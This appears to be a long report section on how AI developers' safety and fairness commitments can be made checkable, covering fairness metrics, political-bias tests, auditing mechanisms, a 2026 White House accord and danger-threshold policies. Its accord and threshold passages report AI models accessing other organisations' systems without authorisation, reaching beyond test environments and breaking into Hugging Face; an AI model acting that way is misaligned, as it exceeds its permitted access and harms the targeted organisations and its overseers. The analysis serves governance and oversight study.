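The conflict can also be too small to matter. If the base rates in the example were 22% and 20%, the false positive rates would be 5.6% and 5%, and a company could reasonably promise to keep both measures within a percentage point. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that a system can come close to meeting all three of their conditions only if the base rates are nearly equal or its predictions are nearly perfect. The conflict was larger in Broward County, where 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants in ProPublica's data reoffended. With those base rates, a tool with equal precision and equal true positive rates would still have a false positive rate about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants. But these base rates count arrests. If police are more likely to arrest Black people for the same conduct, some of the difference in base rates reflects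 policing, and equal precision would build that part of the difference into the score.

A third objection is to statistical parity, the requirement that the tool flag the same share of each group. In the example, the tool flags 50% of group A and 20% of group B. Even a perfect tool would fail this test, since it would flag exactly the people who reoffend. Chouldechova thinks statistical parity suits hiring or admissions, where the law may require equal proportions, but is hard to justify for predicting crime. This is a good reason not to use statistical parity in court, but it does not affect either theorem, because neither assumes parity.

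A broader objection is that no comparison of group averages captures fairness. Chouldechova partly agrees, and calls fairness a social and ethical concept rather than a statistical one. A defendant detained because of a mistaken score has a complaint even if mistakes are equally common in every group. A company persuaded by this could promise something else, such as a right to challenge the score, but it would have to say so, because the public would expect "we test for unfair bias" to involve a measurement.

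### Political even-handedness in language models

Chatbot developers face a similar choice of measures when they promise political neutrality. The promise matters commercially in the United States, where the White House in July 2025 required government contractors to supply "ideologically neutral" AI.

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test built on 1,350 pairs of requests. Each pair covers one topic from opposite political sides, such as a request for an essay defending Republican healthcare policy and a request for one defending the Democrats'. Another AI model grades the two answers on three criteria. The main one, even-handedness, is whether both requests received equally thorough and well-supported help. The other two are how often the tested model acknowledges opposing views and how often it refuses.

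These criteria can rank models differently. Meta's Llama 4 scored lowest of the six models on even-handedness, at 66%, but was among the four that most often acknowledged opposing views. Graders can also disagree about a single criterion. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, OpenAI's GPT-5, used as a grader, sometimes passed a pair of answers in which one sounded helpful and neutral but did not do what the user had asked.

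OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) grades answers to about 500 questions for five faults, including stating political opinions as the model's own and amplifying the user's political stance. A model that wrote equally inflammatory replies to angry liberals and angry conservatives might do well on Anthropic's main criterion but would do badly on OpenAI's test.

Outsiders have proposed measures too. The *Washington Post*'s *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* (Schaul, 2026) asked models for answers of at most 30 words and recorded whether each contained left-leaning arguments, right-leaning arguments or both. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, Yang and colleagues, 2026) had 7,434 Americans rate answers on 20 divisive issues. It calls an answer neutral if the opposing sides approve of it about equally and no other answer would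 raise one side's approval without lowering the other's. The table below gives the *Post*'s figures for each model, as reported in The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*.

| Measure | GPT | Claude | Gemini | Grok |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even-handedness score (Anthropic) | 89% | 95% | 97% | 96% |
| Answers with only left-leaning arguments (Schaul) | 80% | 43% | 7% | 40% |
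| Liberal approval minus conservative approval, on a scale from 0 to 1 (Stray and colleagues) | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.01 |

The researchers tested different versions of the models, so the rows are not strictly comparable. The models' order is fairly stable, with GPT last each time, but the rows can be used to support opposite conclusions. A company could cite a score of 89% or 95% as evidence that it had kept a promise of even-handedness, and a critic could cite the second row as evidence that it had not. Anthropic told the *Post* that such short answers do not reflect how most people use its products, and OpenAI said it could not reproduce the results.

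Other tests rank the models differently. Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026), a Swedish study of about 148,000 texts, singles out GPT for mostly neutral and balanced writing, and Grok for departing from the middle on migration, crime and gender. The two parts of Stray and colleagues' definition also rank the models differently. Grok had the smallest gap in approval between the two sides, but on 95% of the issues some other answer did better with one side without doing worse with the other. GPT had the largest gap, but another answer improved on its own in this way on only 25% of the issues. Language may matter as well. *Clash of Languages* (2026), which applies Anthropic's rubric, reports that neutrality varies with the language of the prompt.

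No theorem prevents a chatbot from doing well on all of these measures, and Gemini's results suggest that a model can do well on several. A developer could therefore promise a minimum score on more than one. Anthropic has published its requests and grading instructions, so outsiders can repeat its test. Stray and colleagues describe the companies' benchmarks as proprietary and opaque, which seems unfair in Anthropic's case.

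Some users will not accept balance under any of these definitions. Stray and colleagues tested answers that gave one paragraph to each side, and on average people's approval of them was less than 10% lower than for answers taking their own side. On abortion, conservatives' approval fell by 26%, which the researchers attributed to disapproval of including the other side at all. One participant, shown a balanced answer about publicly funded vouchers for private schools, objected that there "are not two sides of this coin".

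## What makes a commitment checkable

A developer that promises political even-handedness can prevent some later arguments by saying in advance which test it will use and what score it will reach. Outsiders then know what the promise means, but they still need to see the results, and someone has to check them.

### The parts of a checkable commitment

A commitment that outsiders can check, and that has some force, has eight parts. The table below applies them to a hypothetical promise by Company A to publish the results of every safety test on the day it releases a new general-purpose model.

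| Part | Question | Company A's promise |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | Who must act? | Company A |
| Act | What must it do? | Publish test results on its website |
| Scope | What does the promise cover? | New general-purpose models, and every safety test the company ran on them |
| Deadline or trigger | By when, or after what event? | The day of public release, from 1 March 2027 |
| Pass mark | How much is enough? | All results, including failures, except details that would help someone cause serious harm |
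| Evidence | What can someone else see? | The published report, but not the company's own test records |
| Checker | Who looks? | Nobody in particular |
| Consequence | What happens if the company breaks the promise? | Nothing stated |

The wording is fairly good at specifying what the company must do, but much weaker at specifying how anyone could check. Outsiders can see whether a report appeared on release day, but not whether it is complete. If the company ran forty tests and published the results of thirty-eight, outsiders couldn't tell from the web page that two were missing. Nothing on the website could prove that the company had kept its promise, although a former employee with a copy of the missing results could prove that it hadn't. Promises containing "every" or "never" often have this problem. Company A could reduce it by letting an auditor compare the report with the internal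 records.

The pass mark is the part of a commitment that companies most easily leave out. A developer that promises to "test for dangerous capabilities" can keep that promise by running one test, whatever the result.

A promise can be checkable without saying who will check it or what happens if it is broken. If a company promises that its chatbot will identify itself as a machine, anyone can open the chatbot and check. But people may not bother, and the company may not care if they do. If the commitment is voluntary, the consequence for breaking it usually has to come from customers, employees, investors or the press. A company can also write a consequence into the promise, for example by promising to delay a release until it has published the results.

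### Process and outcome

A company can commit to a process, such as hiring an auditor, or to an outcome, such as its models causing no serious harm. French contract law similarly distinguishes obligations of means from obligations of result. A surgeon normally has an obligation of means, and so must treat a patient competently but does not guarantee a cure.

Process commitments are easier to check than outcome commitments because the company controls whether it takes a promised step, and the evidence exists as soon as the deadline passes. To check an outcome commitment, someone has to decide what counts as serious harm and how much of it to attribute to the model. If a fraudster uses a chatbot to write better letters, it is hard to say how much of the victims' loss the chatbot caused.

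When disasters are rare, even a decade without one hardly helps the public tell a more dangerous company from a safer one. Suppose one company's models have a 1% chance of causing a disaster each year, and another's have a 0.1% chance. The first company would have about a 90% chance of getting through ten years without a disaster (0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.90), compared with 99% for the second.

A company can keep a process commitment completely and still cause the harm it was meant to prevent. The commitment's value depends on whether the required step reduces the risk. In aviation, engineers and regulators have learned which steps do from decades of accident investigations. AI developers have far less evidence about which steps work.

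Some commitments fall between the two. A company could promise that its model will refuse at least 99 of 100 requests for help with chemical weapons in a named test. This promise is about a result, and outsiders could check it before anyone is hurt. But the model might do worse with real users, who phrase their requests differently from those in the test.

### Verifiable claims

*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) examines how outsiders could get the evidence they need to check AI developers' claims. Its 59 authors came from universities, research institutes and companies including OpenAI and Google. They define verifiable claims as falsifiable statements for which people can offer evidence and arguments about how likely the statements are to be true. This is a lower standard than proof, and how certain people can be varies from claim to claim.

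"Toward Trustworthy AI Development" lists examples of claims that developers might make, which vary widely in precision. An auditor could test "We will adhere to the data usage protocols we have specified" with a copy of the protocols and a record of who used the data. But no record would let an auditor test "Broadly, we will act in a way that aligns with society's interests".

In the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *Towards Trustworthy AI*, Haydn Belfield, one of the report's 59 co-authors, says that almost all developers want to act responsibly but have not known what concrete steps to take. On that view, developers mainly lack tools, and the report proposes ten, which it calls mechanisms.

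| Group | Mechanism | How it helps people check a developer |
|---|---|---|
| Institutional | Third-party auditing | An independent examiner sees confidential material and judges whether a claim is accurate |
| Institutional | Red team exercises | Testers imitate attackers to find flaws |
| Institutional | Bias and safety bounties | The developer pays outsiders who find and report flaws |
| Institutional | Sharing of AI incidents | Developers publish cases of undesired behaviour, so others learn what to ask about |
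| Software | Audit trails | Records of how a developer built and used a system help investigators trace what went wrong |
| Software | Interpretability | Methods for understanding a model's workings help auditors assess its risks |
| Software | Privacy-preserving machine learning | Techniques that limit access to personal data support promises about privacy |
| Hardware | Secure hardware | Chips isolate data and models from the rest of the computer, which an intruder may control |
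| Hardware | High-precision compute measurement | A standard way of counting computing power makes developers' reports comparable |
| Hardware | Computing power for academics | Public funding lets independent researchers test claims about large models |

**Third-party auditing**, or external audit, lets an outsider check a developer's claim against private material without making that material public. A developer has good reasons not to publish trade secrets, personal data or details that criminals could use, but it can also use those reasons to avoid scrutiny. The auditor gets secure access to the material, compares it with the claim and reports a conclusion. For Company A, the auditor would count the tests in the internal records and state whether any were missing from the website.

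The public then has to trust the auditor instead of the company. If the company chooses and pays the auditor, an auditor who finds fault may lose a client. Brundage and colleagues suggest that reputation can keep auditors honest, as they think it does in financial accounting. They also consider licensing auditors, but are unsure whether this could work for such varied AI systems.

They describe four possible arrangements:

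- an independent body that has government backing and can impose sanctions;
- an audit entirely within government, involving several agencies;
- an audit by one or more private expert organisations;
- an internal audit, after which the company publishes some or all of the results.

The last of these leaves the company in charge of the evidence, so it assures outsiders much less than an audit by a body with powers of its own. Government could also create what the report calls a regulatory market, in which it would set a required outcome, such as a level of safety, and private bodies would compete to design and carry out the oversight. In 2020 nobody had established techniques for auditing AI systems, so the report recommended only that a task force study how to conduct and pay for audits. Developers and evaluators still disagree about how much access an auditor should have.

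**High-precision compute measurement** could help reveal what a company has left out of a report. Training a large model takes a vast number of arithmetic operations, which chips in data centres perform. Suppose a company promises to disclose every large training run, and over 90 days it discloses one run of 1 × 10²⁵ operations. An auditor finds that it has 10,000 chips, each able to perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, and that they ran at 40% of capacity on average. Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds, so the chips performed:

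10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.8 million ≈ 3.1 × 10²⁵ operations

That is three times what the company disclosed. The company may have used the rest to answer customers' questions or run small experiments, but the auditor now knows to ask how it was used. Brundage and colleagues suggest that such a gap between available and reported computing power could expose unreported activity.

Computing power is harder to count in practice. A bare count of operations can mislead, because chips can calculate with numbers of 8 bits or 64 bits, and operations on the shorter numbers need less hardware. A project may also start from a model that someone else trained, and it is unclear how to count the computing power used to train that model. The report therefore recommends that one or more companies try detailed measurement on a single project, rather than asking every developer for full accounts. It leaves open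 who should see the figures.

Avin, Belfield and colleagues (2021) returned to the subject in *Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI*, a short article in *Science*. They discuss mechanisms such as red teams, external audits, bounties and incident sharing as ways for developers to earn trust if they are trustworthy. That condition suggests asking of any commitment whether a careless company would find it harder to keep than a careful one. Both can pay an auditor, but only the careful company is likely to get a good report from a thorough one.

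### From values to ratings

An auditor with full access still needs to know what to look for and how much of it is enough. The AI Ethics Impact Group, led by the German engineering association VDE and the foundation Bertelsmann Stiftung, addressed this in *From Principles to Practice* (2020). Its VCIO scheme has four levels: values, criteria, indicators and observables.

Transparency, one of the values, is too broad to measure, so the group breaks it down into criteria. One criterion is that the developer discloses where its data came from. An indicator turns this criterion into a question: has the developer documented the data's origin? The observables are the possible answers, ranked from best to worst. At the top, the developer keeps a log of all the data it used to train and run the system, and tracks each version. In the middle, an intermediary such as the data supplier keeps the log.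 At the bottom, nobody keeps a log.

If Company B buys its training data from a supplier that keeps good records, it gets the middle rating on this indicator. Evaluators answer the other questions about transparency in the same way, then combine the answers into a grade from A to G, like the energy label on a refrigerator. The group's proposed label shows separate grades for transparency, accountability, privacy, justice, reliability and environmental sustainability.

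VCIO provides a scale and identifies the evidence, but it is not itself a commitment. Someone must still decide which grade is good enough, and the group expects the answer to depend on how risky the use is. A company could turn it into a commitment by promising that from next January it will sell no recruitment software graded below B for justice, and that an outside evaluator will do the grading.

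Specifying a principle under this scheme still requires value judgements, because people have to choose the criteria and decide how much each indicator counts towards the grade. Two companies with a C for transparency may also have different faults, since one may keep poor records while the other keeps good records but explains them badly. A complete log shows that a company knows where its data came from, but the company may still have had no right to use them.

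### The White House accord of 2026

On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump and executives of six companies signed a two-page agreement. It is known as both the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities and the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is Trump's new term for AI). The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI, though later reports list SpaceX instead of xAI. Several of them had already made voluntary commitments at the White House in 2023.

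As Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, summarises the text, companies that train and deploy frontier models should establish four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor the models' capabilities and alignment (whether they behave as their developers intend) during training and deployment. The controls cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks. Companies should also ensure that models do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways.
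2. An internal team checks that the controls are working and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors oversees this work, receives reports from the teams and auditors, and ensures that the company fixes problems.

Most of this concerns process, but the sentence about hacking concerns an outcome, which three of the signatories had recently failed to achieve. Mascellino notes that Anthropic had reported four cases of its Claude models getting into other organisations' systems without authorisation, and that Meta and OpenAI had disclosed incidents in which models reached beyond their test environments. The companies disclosed all these cases themselves, and outsiders will depend heavily on such disclosures to know whether the companies are keeping this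 part of the accord.

The accord set no dates, but on 3 December the White House published deadlines that the companies had agreed with its AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force. The first two columns below follow the list in Stan (2026), *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

| Deadline | Commitment | What could show that a company kept it | What it leaves open |
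|---|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | The company names the team's head and describes its job | Whether managers must act on its warnings |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | The company names the auditor, and the auditor confirms it | What the auditor may see, what it must find and when it must finish |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | The company publishes them | How strong the controls will be |
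| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place | The company publishes the standards, or the auditor confirms them | How high the minimum is |
| 31 January 2027 | "Aim to hold" a compliance review, at a meeting of an independent committee of directors | The committee meets | Whether a company that holds no meeting has broken its word |

The deadlines are an improvement. If a company has no auditor on 1 January, it has broken its commitment, and checking this requires no theory of ethics. But a company would still keep its commitment to hire an auditor if it hired one on 31 December, let it examine a single model and received a damning report in 2028.

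The December items are also not specifications of the September ones in Richardson's sense, because a company can keep the December items without keeping the September ones. In September the companies agreed that an external auditor should assess whether their controls work. A company can keep the December item by hiring an auditor, even if it never gets that assessment, so the item is a first step towards the September commitment and cannot replace it.

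"Aim to" causes a different problem, because the company can say it tried even if no committee meets by the end of January. A critic would then have to show what its directors intended, which outsiders can rarely do. If the commitment left out "aim to", the minutes of a meeting would be enough to check it.

The commitment on minimum standards lets each company choose the standards it must meet. Financial auditors check a company's accounts against rules the company did not write, but an AI auditor may have only the developer's own standards to work with. A common standard may come later, since the signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop standards and best practices. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, may also allow the industry to set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards, according to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task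 force* (Daws, 2026). This would give auditors a common standard, although the companies would have a large say in how demanding it was.

The accord is weakest on the consequences of breaking it. The White House announced no means of enforcement, according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Trump called the accord "morally binding", praised the companies' "self-policing" and told reporters that it is very hard for outsiders to get into such complex models. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The task force has since told companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). But it has no statutory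 authority (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*), so it is unclear what it could do to a company that ignored it.

Supporters see the accord as a beginning. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told reporters that it "is a start", and Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, calls it in many ways a positive step, while noting that it leaves questions about governing frontier AI unanswered. The companies did go from no dates to five in about nine weeks, and they could fill the other gaps in the same way. For example, each could promise the following:

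> By 31 December 2026 we will name an auditor that does no other work for us. By 30 June 2027 it will publish its opinion on whether each control in our roadmap worked in tests that it chose. If a control failed, we will release no new model until the auditor confirms that we have fixed it.

This invented version has a checker, an end date, public evidence and a consequence. Whether a company passes still depends partly on the auditor's judgement of what counts as a working control. A company might fairly object that a trivial failure could delay a product for months, or that publishing a list of failures would help attackers. The companies agreed to hire an auditor without having to settle these serious disputes.

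### The objection from Goodhart's law

Critics of checkable commitments worry that companies will do what outsiders can check and neglect what matters more. Their worry reflects Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to become less informative once people have a reason to improve it for its own sake. For example, a school under pressure to raise exam results may teach pupils to pass exams, and the results then become a worse measure of how much they have learned.

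*Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (Holmström and Milgrom, 1991) models this kind of crowding out formally. A worker divides effort between several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure well. If effort on one task makes effort on another harder, stronger rewards for the measurable task draw effort away from the rest. Sometimes the employer does best to offer no reward for measured performance. A safety team faces a choice like the worker's when it can spend the week either completing documents for an auditor or investigating a strange result that no auditor has asked about.

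Brundage and colleagues accept much of this. They acknowledge that narrow properties are easier to verify than general ones, though the general ones tend to matter more to society, and that performance on one safety metric is easier to verify than safety as a whole. They also warn that some of their own mechanisms could mislead. For instance, if every company used the same style of red teaming, all of them might miss the same flaw and feel safer than they were.

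A company can also meet a requirement on paper without changing its decisions. Duball relays a *New York Times* report that OpenAI's staff raised security concerns months before the company's models broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, and that those concerns went unheeded. If that is accurate, OpenAI already had people who saw the problem, so a rule requiring a safety team would have made no difference unless managers had to respond to the team's concerns.

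One reply is that vague commitments don't protect the important work either. A company that promises only to "act responsibly" can neglect both the documents and the strange result without anyone being able to show that it broke its word. So the objection applies only to companies that would have done the important work without the checks. Some would have, and paperwork may hurt a careful company with a small safety team more than it helps a careless one.

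Evidence from medicine suggests that a crude target can do good even when people distort their behaviour to meet it. English hospitals came under strong pressure to deal with emergency patients within four hours. Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2018), in *Saving Lives by Tying Hands*, estimated that the policy cut affected patients' waits by 19 minutes. It also led doctors to admit more patients to expensive hospital beds. Yet deaths among the affected patients fell by 14%, probably because of the shorter waits.

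The target worked because long waits are themselves dangerous, so a hospital that reduced them was likely to help patients even if its managers cared only about the figure. Hiring an auditor has no such direct effect on safety. Researchers could also count deaths to find out whether the target did more good than harm. A useless measure against rare AI disasters might survive for years because nothing had yet gone wrong.

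Companies and auditors can make box-ticking harder. An auditor can choose its tests after the company has finished preparing, so that the company cannot train a model to pass them. Bounties reward outsiders for finding problems that nobody thought to list. Auditors in other safety-critical industries use frameworks that require a company to state a claim, argue for it and supply evidence. The auditor then judges whether the argument holds. This allows more judgement than a checklist does, but it makes the result harder for the public to check, because two competent auditors may disagree.

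Stronger consequences make the problem worse, because a company that would have to postpone a product worth billions if it failed an audit has a strong reason to find a lenient auditor or define the controls narrowly. Under the current White House accord, companies have more to gain from appearing to comply than they have to lose from a bad report. The signatories accepted that it might eventually make sense for Congress to turn the four commitments into law. If Congress did so, it would need to decide who chooses the auditor before it set the penalties.

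## Commitments that depend on a danger threshold

An if-then commitment applies only under a stated condition, usually that a model has acquired a dangerous capability. By contrast, the companies that signed the White House accord agreed to hire auditors however dangerous their models turn out to be. Frontier developers have published if-then commitments since late 2023, mostly about dangers that did not exist yet. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* gave an early description of the approach, in which a company sets thresholds in advance, commits to specific safeguards at each one, and prepares to pause if the safeguards are not in place.

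A complete if-then commitment has four parts: a threshold, a test of whether a model has crossed it, the safeguards the company must then have, and what the company does if those safeguards are not ready. Companies publish these commitments in frontier safety frameworks or policies, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework.

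### A worked example

Holden Karnofsky helped develop the idea of tying commitments to a danger threshold in 2023 with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and explained it in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment. His main example is a model that could replace an expert adviser on chemical or biological weapons. Few people have the expertise to build such weapons, and fewer still want to. A model that supplied the expertise to anyone who asked would remove one of the main obstacles.

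A model crosses the danger threshold if its advice would give a malicious person a substantial chance, for instance more than 10%, of producing and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. Karnofsky imagines this person as having a college education, no relevant expertise, and perhaps $50,000 and six months to spend.

The company may release such a model only in ways that reliably stop a determined user from getting this advice. It must also protect the model's weights, the numbers learned in training that are needed to run it. Someone who stole the weights could undo the training that makes the model refuse dangerous requests.

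A company that cannot provide both safeguards must not release the model or even store it. In practice, the company would have to pause development when a model came close to the threshold.

In an ideal test, researchers would ask novices to make a weapon, give the model to only half of them, and compare the results, but nobody can run that experiment safely. Researchers can approximate it with harmless laboratory tasks of similar difficulty, but this is slow and expensive, so in 2024 most developers relied on much easier tests, such as questions about biology.

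A model that does badly on easy test questions is unlikely to be a good adviser, but one that does well may or may not be. Once a model passes the easy tests, a company has to pay for harder ones or act as if the model had crossed the threshold. Anthropic met this problem with a different threshold, for models that can automate AI research. In February 2026 it judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed that threshold, but acknowledged that ruling this out was getting harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Karnofsky recommends making the safeguards compulsory when tests suggest that a model is near the threshold.

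### Why people who disagree about the danger can accept it

Karnofsky presents the commitment as a compromise between people who expect the dangerous capability soon and people who doubt it will ever appear. The first group expects the commitment to lead to important safeguards, and the second expects it to require little more than some tests. AI Lab Watch, a site that tracks AI companies' safety practices, makes a similar case for commitments that depend on warning signs.

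Suppose, for example, that testing a model costs $1 million and the safeguards cost $50 million. A sceptic thinks there is a 1% chance that the model is dangerous, and a pessimist thinks there is a 50% chance. If it is dangerous, the safeguards prevent harm that both value at $500 million.

The sceptic would reject a rule that every model must have the safeguards, because it costs $50 million and prevents an expected $5 million of harm. But the if-then version costs the sceptic an expected $1.5 million, which is $1 million for the test plus a 1% chance of spending $50 million. That is a good price for preventing $5 million of harm. The pessimist accepts it too. More generally, if p is the chance of danger, B the harm prevented, C the cost of the safeguards and T the cost of the test, a commitment with a perfect test is worthwhile when

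p × (B − C) > T

When testing is cheap, people with very different estimates of p can accept the same commitment. Here, anyone who puts p above about 0.2% should accept it.

The agreement depends on how reliably the test detects dangerous models. If the test misses one in five, the pessimist's expected gain from the if-then version falls from $224 million to $179 million. Requiring the safeguards for every model would give the pessimist an expected gain of $200 million, so the pessimist now has a reason to insist on that instead. Karnofsky concedes that testers will probably never be able to rule out a dangerous capability completely, and that the approach is unlikely to be cautious enough for some people who think the risks are huge and imminent.

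The example also assumes that both sides agree on B and C, but they may disagree because their values differ. One person may count only deaths, while another also counts the research that chemists could not do because a cautious model refused to help. Karnofsky does not specify how much damage is "catastrophic". Releasing a model's weights to the public raises the same difficulty, because it can bring large benefits but lets anyone remove the safeguards. Two people could agree on what a model can do and still disagree about whether to release its weights.

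### Capability and risk

A capability threshold describes what a model can do. A risk threshold sets how much danger is acceptable after the company has added its safeguards. Suppose 100 people a year try to use a model to build a weapon, and anyone who gets past the safeguards has a 10% chance of succeeding. If the safeguards stop 90 of the 100, the model contributes to about one attack a year. If they stop 99, that falls to about one every ten years. The risk differs tenfold even though the model's capability is the same.

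Capability thresholds are easier to test than risk thresholds, because a company can measure how well its model answers questions, but nobody knows how many people will attempt an attack. A capability threshold does not determine how good the company's safeguards must be. To set that standard, someone has to decide whether, for example, one attack in ten years is tolerable. The people who might die in such an attack have no part in the decision, and most of them will have gained less from the model than the company's shareholders.

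Companies mostly answer this question in words rather than numbers. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model with a "High" capability may go on sale only once safeguards "sufficiently" minimise the risk of severe harm. A "Critical" capability requires such safeguards during development as well. An internal group of OpenAI leaders recommends which safeguards are enough, and the company's leadership can accept or reject the advice. The companies that made commitments in Seoul in 2024 promised to define "intolerable" risk, but applying that word, like "sufficiently", requires a number or someone to judge what it covers.

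In the version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) in force since July, Anthropic promises to publish a Risk Report every three to six months that estimates the remaining danger and explains whether the benefits to the world justify it. The chief executive and another senior official normally make the final decision. The reports let critics see the value judgement, but a critic who thinks a company should never trade other people's safety for wider benefits will object to weighing the two at all.

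### "We will if our competitors will"

A company may think a safeguard is worthwhile and still refuse to adopt it alone. If it delays a model for six months and its rivals don't, it loses customers, and the public may be no safer. AI Lab Watch suggests that such a company should promise to adopt the safeguard if it gets assurance that all other frontier developers will too, and explain what would count as assurance.

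Anthropic adopted a version of this in February 2026, when it rewrote its policy. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the old policy matched each level of capability with safeguards to keep risk acceptable, and that Anthropic had committed to pause development. Anthropic now argues that if one careful developer paused while others went ahead, the least careful would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes one executive as saying it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

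Anthropic's current policy separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For models that could replace the rare experts able to design new biological weapons, the policy recommends that every developer make a strong argument that even well-funded attackers could not misuse or steal the model. Anthropic itself plans to extend its existing protections to more kinds of requests and to advise governments on detecting the threat. Even if this plan fully succeeded, Anthropic might not meet the recommendation.

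Anthropic also promises to delay development or release, if necessary, in two situations involving models that can automate AI research. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument, it will match their safeguards.

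Karnofsky had suggested a different way to deal with rivals, an "escape clause" that lets a company stop keeping its commitments if a developer not bound by them is close to building a more capable model. OpenAI similarly announced in 2025 that it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system, as *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements* (2025) reported. These forms of commitment differ most when a company cannot tell what its rivals are doing.

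| Form of commitment | What the company promises | If it cannot tell what rivals are doing |
|---|---|---|
| Unconditional | To delay until the safeguards are ready | It must delay |
| With an escape clause | To delay unless a careless rival is close to overtaking it | It must delay |
| Conditional on competitors | To delay if there is strong evidence that rivals are being careful | It may go ahead |

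Companies keep their plans private, so the outcome will often depend on the last column. Anthropic acknowledges that it will often lack the information to know whether its conditions hold. If every company waited for strong evidence that the others were being careful before stopping, all of them could go ahead even though each sincerely preferred that everyone stop. Outside auditors could help by giving each company evidence about the others.

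Anthropic's argument against pausing alone depends on a prediction about how rivals would behave, and the company has a commercial interest in believing that prediction. The argument is still plausible for a long pause. A company can clearly pause alone for a short time, because OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026 without waiting for anyone else. But that twelve-day pause is little evidence of what would happen to a company that stopped for a year.

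OpenAI now wants collective limits as well. Its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for "pacing the frontier" through joint action by developers and government intervention. OpenAI later proposed shared thresholds at which every developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before continuing. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), OpenAI did not specify where the thresholds would be or how developers would pass the first check.

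### What changed in 2025 and 2026

The table lists the main changes that Anthropic and OpenAI made to their rules.

| Date | Company | Change | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Anthropic | Added a threshold for models that could substantially help a state's weapons programme; dropped a promise to define tests for the next safety level in advance | Mixed |
| April 2025 | OpenAI | Replaced four danger levels with two; allowed itself to respond to a rival's high-risk release | Weaker where rivals are careless |
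| May 2025 | Anthropic | Removed sophisticated insiders from the list of thieves its security standard must stop | Weaker |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | Dropped its promise to pause regardless of rivals; introduced Risk Reports and public safety goals | Weaker on pausing, stronger on disclosure |
| April 2026 | Anthropic | Let its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, demand outside reviews of Risk Reports and approve the reviewers | Stronger |
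| August 2026 | OpenAI | Required monitoring of all reinforcement learning (training by reward), and of evaluations with tools, for its more capable models | Stronger |

The pause clauses always differed. In 2023 OpenAI ruled out further development of any model whose risk remained "critical" after safeguards. Google DeepMind's 2024 framework, which Karnofsky quotes, was looser. If a model reached a threshold before the safeguards were ready, the company would put deployment or development on hold "or implement additional protocols", such as more precise warning tests, so it could keep the commitment without pausing. It could also choose safeguards case by case. Semafor reports that in early 2026 Google DeepMind's chief executive joined Anthropic's in suggesting that no single company could slow down without help from regulators.

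Anthropic's wording has moved from fixed lists of safeguards towards "strong arguments" that a model is safe. Anthropic found the lists too rigid, but it admits that developers may have very different ideas of what makes an argument strong. It must get an outside review of a Risk Report if the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for one, or if the report covers a model that can automate AI research and leaves out information that readers need to judge the risk. It also promises that a third party will check about once a year whether Anthropic followed its own procedures.

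### Whether the standards hold back a release

OpenAI's highest danger threshold is Critical. A model reaches it for cybersecurity if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. On 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that its upcoming model Astra had reached this threshold. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules. On 18 August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on models intended for release, and put its largest planned training run of that kind on hold. The new monitoring uses extra computing power equal to about 20% of the computing it monitors. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the Critical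 rating and announced stronger safeguards for release.

This is close to what Karnofsky had described. OpenAI acted before it was certain and accepted the delay. But another unreleased model had already broken into Hugging Face in July. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI had not been monitoring that model because it had underestimated what the model could do. An if-then commitment offers little protection when the company misjudges whether the condition has been met.

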